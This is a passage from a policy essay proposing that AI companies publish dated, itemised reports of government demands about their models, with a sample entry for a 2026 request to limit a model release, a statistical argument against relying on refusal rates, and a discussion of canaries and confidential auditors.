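The rule must also cover joint demands, such as the subpoena that 42 states sent to OpenAI, which counts as one demand with 42 issuers. The subpoena asks for documents rather than a change to ChatGPT, so it would belong in a separate list until the states asked OpenAI to change something.

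Hegseth's January order applied one policy to every company that sells AI services to the Pentagon. Each supplier should publish its own entry with a shared reference number. Readers could then compare how the companies answered the same demand at the same time, which nobody outside the Pentagon can do now.

| Field | What the company publishes | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The agency and office, and whether it is also a customer | Tell a buyer's terms from a regulator's order |
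| Legal force | Request, proposed contract term or binding order, with the law cited and any threat | Avoid treating obedience to an order as a change of attitude |
| Content | The model, the change and the deadline | Match similar demands across years and companies |
| Response | Agreed, narrowed, refused, sued or undecided, with dates | See partial resistance that a compliance rate hides |
| Result | What happened to the model or contract | Check whether a refusal lasted |
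| Later costs | Penalties, lost contracts or investigations by the same government within two years, with the official reason | Look for retaliation without relying on the company's opinion |
| Secrecy | The number of entries delayed or withheld, and why | Judge how much is missing |

The company would have to update old entries, since harm to it can come long after a refusal. It should list any such harm without claiming that the refusal caused it. Even after reading the internal memo, the California and Washington judges disagreed about why the Pentagon punished Anthropic, and a company's own account of an official's motives would be weaker evidence than either ruling.

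For secret demands, delayed publication would be more useful than numerical bands. OpenAI reports national security orders every six months in a band of 0–249, while Anthropic reports them once a year, after a one-year delay, in a band of 0–99. Either band would be useless for deployment demands, because a company that received five would publish the same "0–99" as one that received none or ninety.

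An exact entry published a year late would be far more informative. If the delayed entry would still reveal something classified, the company could count it as withheld and describe its general type. SB 53 has a similar rule for safety documents. A developer may remove material to protect national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

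### A sample entry

The GPT-5.6 request is a good test case because OpenAI disclosed it. On 26 June 2026 the company announced a limited preview of the model for "a small group of trusted partners" and said it was doing so at the government's request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). The press had reported the request the day before, and Stratfor's *U.S.: Trump Administration Asks OpenAI To Limit Release of Next Frontier Model* (2026) gives the reported terms.

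| Field | Entry for OpenAI, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Issuer | White House; office not public |
| Date received | No later than 25 June; exact date not public |
| Legal force | Request; no law publicly cited |
| Content | Release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved organisations |
| Response | Agreed; limited preview began on 26 June |
| Changes negotiated | Not public |
| Result | Wide release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began |
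| Later costs | None publicly known |
| Secrecy | OpenAI disclosed the request in its launch announcement |

Only OpenAI and the White House can supply the missing facts, which affect how to classify the case. If OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June, agreeing delayed the release by 13 days. If it had planned a preview anyway, the request may have changed little except who took part. If officials first asked for three months, OpenAI narrowed the demand, and classifying its response as "agreed" would be wrong.

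An entry that recorded the government's original request, the planned release date and the final terms would let readers judge whether the company gave in. News reports can't settle this. Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, presented OpenAI's decision as a concession, whereas OpenAI described it as part of its "ongoing engagement with the US government".

### Why rates would mislead

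Suppose an AI company refuses three of five demands in the year before a government punishes it, and one of five in the year after. Its refusal rate has fallen from 60% to 20%, so it appears to resist much less than before.

If the punishment made no difference and the demands were alike, an exact test gives a 26% chance of a drop in refusals at least this large. The company refused four of the ten demands, and there are 210 equally likely ways to choose four from ten. In 50 of them, three refusals are in the first year and one is in the second. In another five, all four are in the first year, which makes 55 out of 210.

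With more demands, the same fall would be much stronger evidence.

| Demands each year | Refusals before | Refusals after | Probability of so large a fall by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 26% |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 8% |
| 20 | 12 | 4 | 1% |

With five demands a year, refusals would have to fall by at least four for the probability to drop below the usual 5% threshold. The test would therefore miss most real changes. If punishment cut a company's chance of refusing each demand from 60% to 20%, refusals would fall by four or more only about 14% of the time. Finding no significant change would not show that the company was still as likely to refuse.

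Combining four companies that each receive five demands a year would give 20 cases a year, but this assumes that the companies received similar demands and had the same reason to be afraid. The cases may also not be independent, because an official may send the same request to all four companies, and the companies may consult one another before answering. The 20 cases would then be weaker evidence than 20 independent ones.

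Even a result that chance can't explain may have nothing to do with retaliation, because the later demands may have had more legal force, as in Anthropic's case.

Descriptions of individual demands would let readers compare similar cases. Two nearly identical requests to delay a model, one before a punishment and one after, would be more informative than the two annual rates. If the company responded differently, that still wouldn't prove that the punishment caused the change, since the second model might be more dangerous. But the descriptions would include that difference, and a reader could ask the company about it. They would also show whether agencies were replacing requests with orders.

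Neither the rates nor the descriptions in a report would capture all government influence. A company that expects the Pentagon to object to a restriction may remove it before anyone asks, leaving no demand to report. Readers could look for such cases by comparing successive versions of a company's usage policy, although the policy might have changed for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Objections to publishing

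Classified contracts are an obvious obstacle to such a report. The Pentagon won't let a supplier describe how the military uses a model in an operation, and a list of rejected uses might reveal what the Pentagon was planning. But the terms of a contract are often less sensitive than the missions carried out under it. The public learned what the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about from statements and court papers that left out operational details. A report could describe most contract demands in similar detail. Some would remain secret, and readers would have to limit their conclusions according to the number of entries withheld.

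Companies that refuse may also fear that publication will make them targets. The agency that made the demand already knows about the refusal, but once others learn of it, other agencies might join in, politicians might attack the company, and customers might worry, as some of Anthropic's did. An official who might have quietly let a refusal pass may also feel obliged to respond once it appears in a public list.

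The strongest objection is that a report could provoke more retaliation and so reduce the resistance it was meant to measure. Delaying publication by a year would remove much of this danger by giving both sides time to settle. Several companies could also publish on the same day in the same neutral format, so that no single refusal looked like a provocation.

Joint publication would need to include companies that usually agree to government demands, and they have less to gain from taking part. If only companies proud of their refusals published, readers would get a very flattering picture of the industry. A law could require every company to report, though Bommasani and colleagues note that compulsory disclosure can conflict with the First Amendment in the United States. Ross notes that mandatory reports on other subjects have already weakened support for voluntary reports inside some companies,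 especially where staff are short of time.

Officials could keep a demand out of the count by making it over the phone. Ross describes a similar problem with social media, where authorities flag posts under a platform's own rules and most reports don't record the flags as government demands. An AI company could reduce the problem by requiring staff to log every such contact and ask the official to confirm it in writing. OpenAI already requires governments to send demands to restrict content in writing, from an official government email address. It could apply the same rule to requests about releasing a model.

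That rule works only if the company wants it to. An executive who hopes for a contract may prefer not to ask an official for an email, and a remark over dinner can be too vague to log. Still, Ross points out that companies might not track demands carefully, or at all, if they didn't have to report them. A log would at least give later investigators or a court a record to examine.

A company could also stage refusals for publicity. It might reject four trivial requests, accept one that mattered and advertise an 80% refusal rate. Google's public fight over search queries in 2006, days before it launched a censored search engine in China, shows why readers should be suspicious of a single refusal. Full entries make this harder because they list the accepted demand beside the rejected ones, with the legal force of each and any consequences for the company. A company could still describe an ordinary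 negotiation as a brave stand, and only someone who has seen the correspondence could check.

### A canary or a confidential auditor

A canary, a public statement of things a company has never done, would take less work than a full report. The network company Cloudflare (2026) publishes a dated list of such things, including weakening its encryption at the request of law enforcement or anyone else. An AI company could state that it has never weakened a model's safeguards, or secretly changed a model's answers, at a government's request.

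Unlike a canary that covers secret orders received, Cloudflare's statement could truthfully stay in place even after the company had rejected a hundred demands to weaken its encryption. If the statement disappeared, the most likely explanation would be that the company had given in. An AI version would therefore reveal a serious concession, but not how many demands the company had refused before it.

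Any promise in such a report would have to be narrow, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could now say that it had never changed the terms or timing of a release under government pressure. A promise about secret changes to a model's answers would be easier to keep and more useful to ordinary users, who can't reliably detect such changes. But it would not cover the public disputes over contracts and release dates that made up most of the known cases in 2026.

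A confidential auditor could learn much more by reading the company's log, emails and draft contracts, and would then publish an opinion on whether the public entries were complete and accurately labelled. With only five or ten deployment demands a year, the auditor could read every file and interview the people who negotiated, whereas an audit of user data demands would have to sample from thousands. This review would be the best protection against staged refusals, and it would reveal whether a company had recorded a narrowed demand as full agreement.

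However, the government would control part of the auditor's access. Reading a classified contract requires a security clearance and permission to see the material, and the agency whose demands are under review could refuse either. The Global Network Initiative's assessors faced the same limit with secret surveillance orders. A company that hired its own auditor could choose a lenient one, so an outside body should appoint the auditor.

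If a company published only an auditor's opinion, readers would have to trust a summary of a few cases they couldn't see. "The company resisted appropriately" might mean that it refused five demands, or that it objected politely to all five and then complied. The auditor is therefore more useful as a check on a public report than as a replacement for one. Readers could learn what each government wanted from entries published after a delay, and the auditor could confirm how many others the company had withheld. Neither the entries nor the audit would reveal a demand made by telephone if everyone involved had agreed not to record it.
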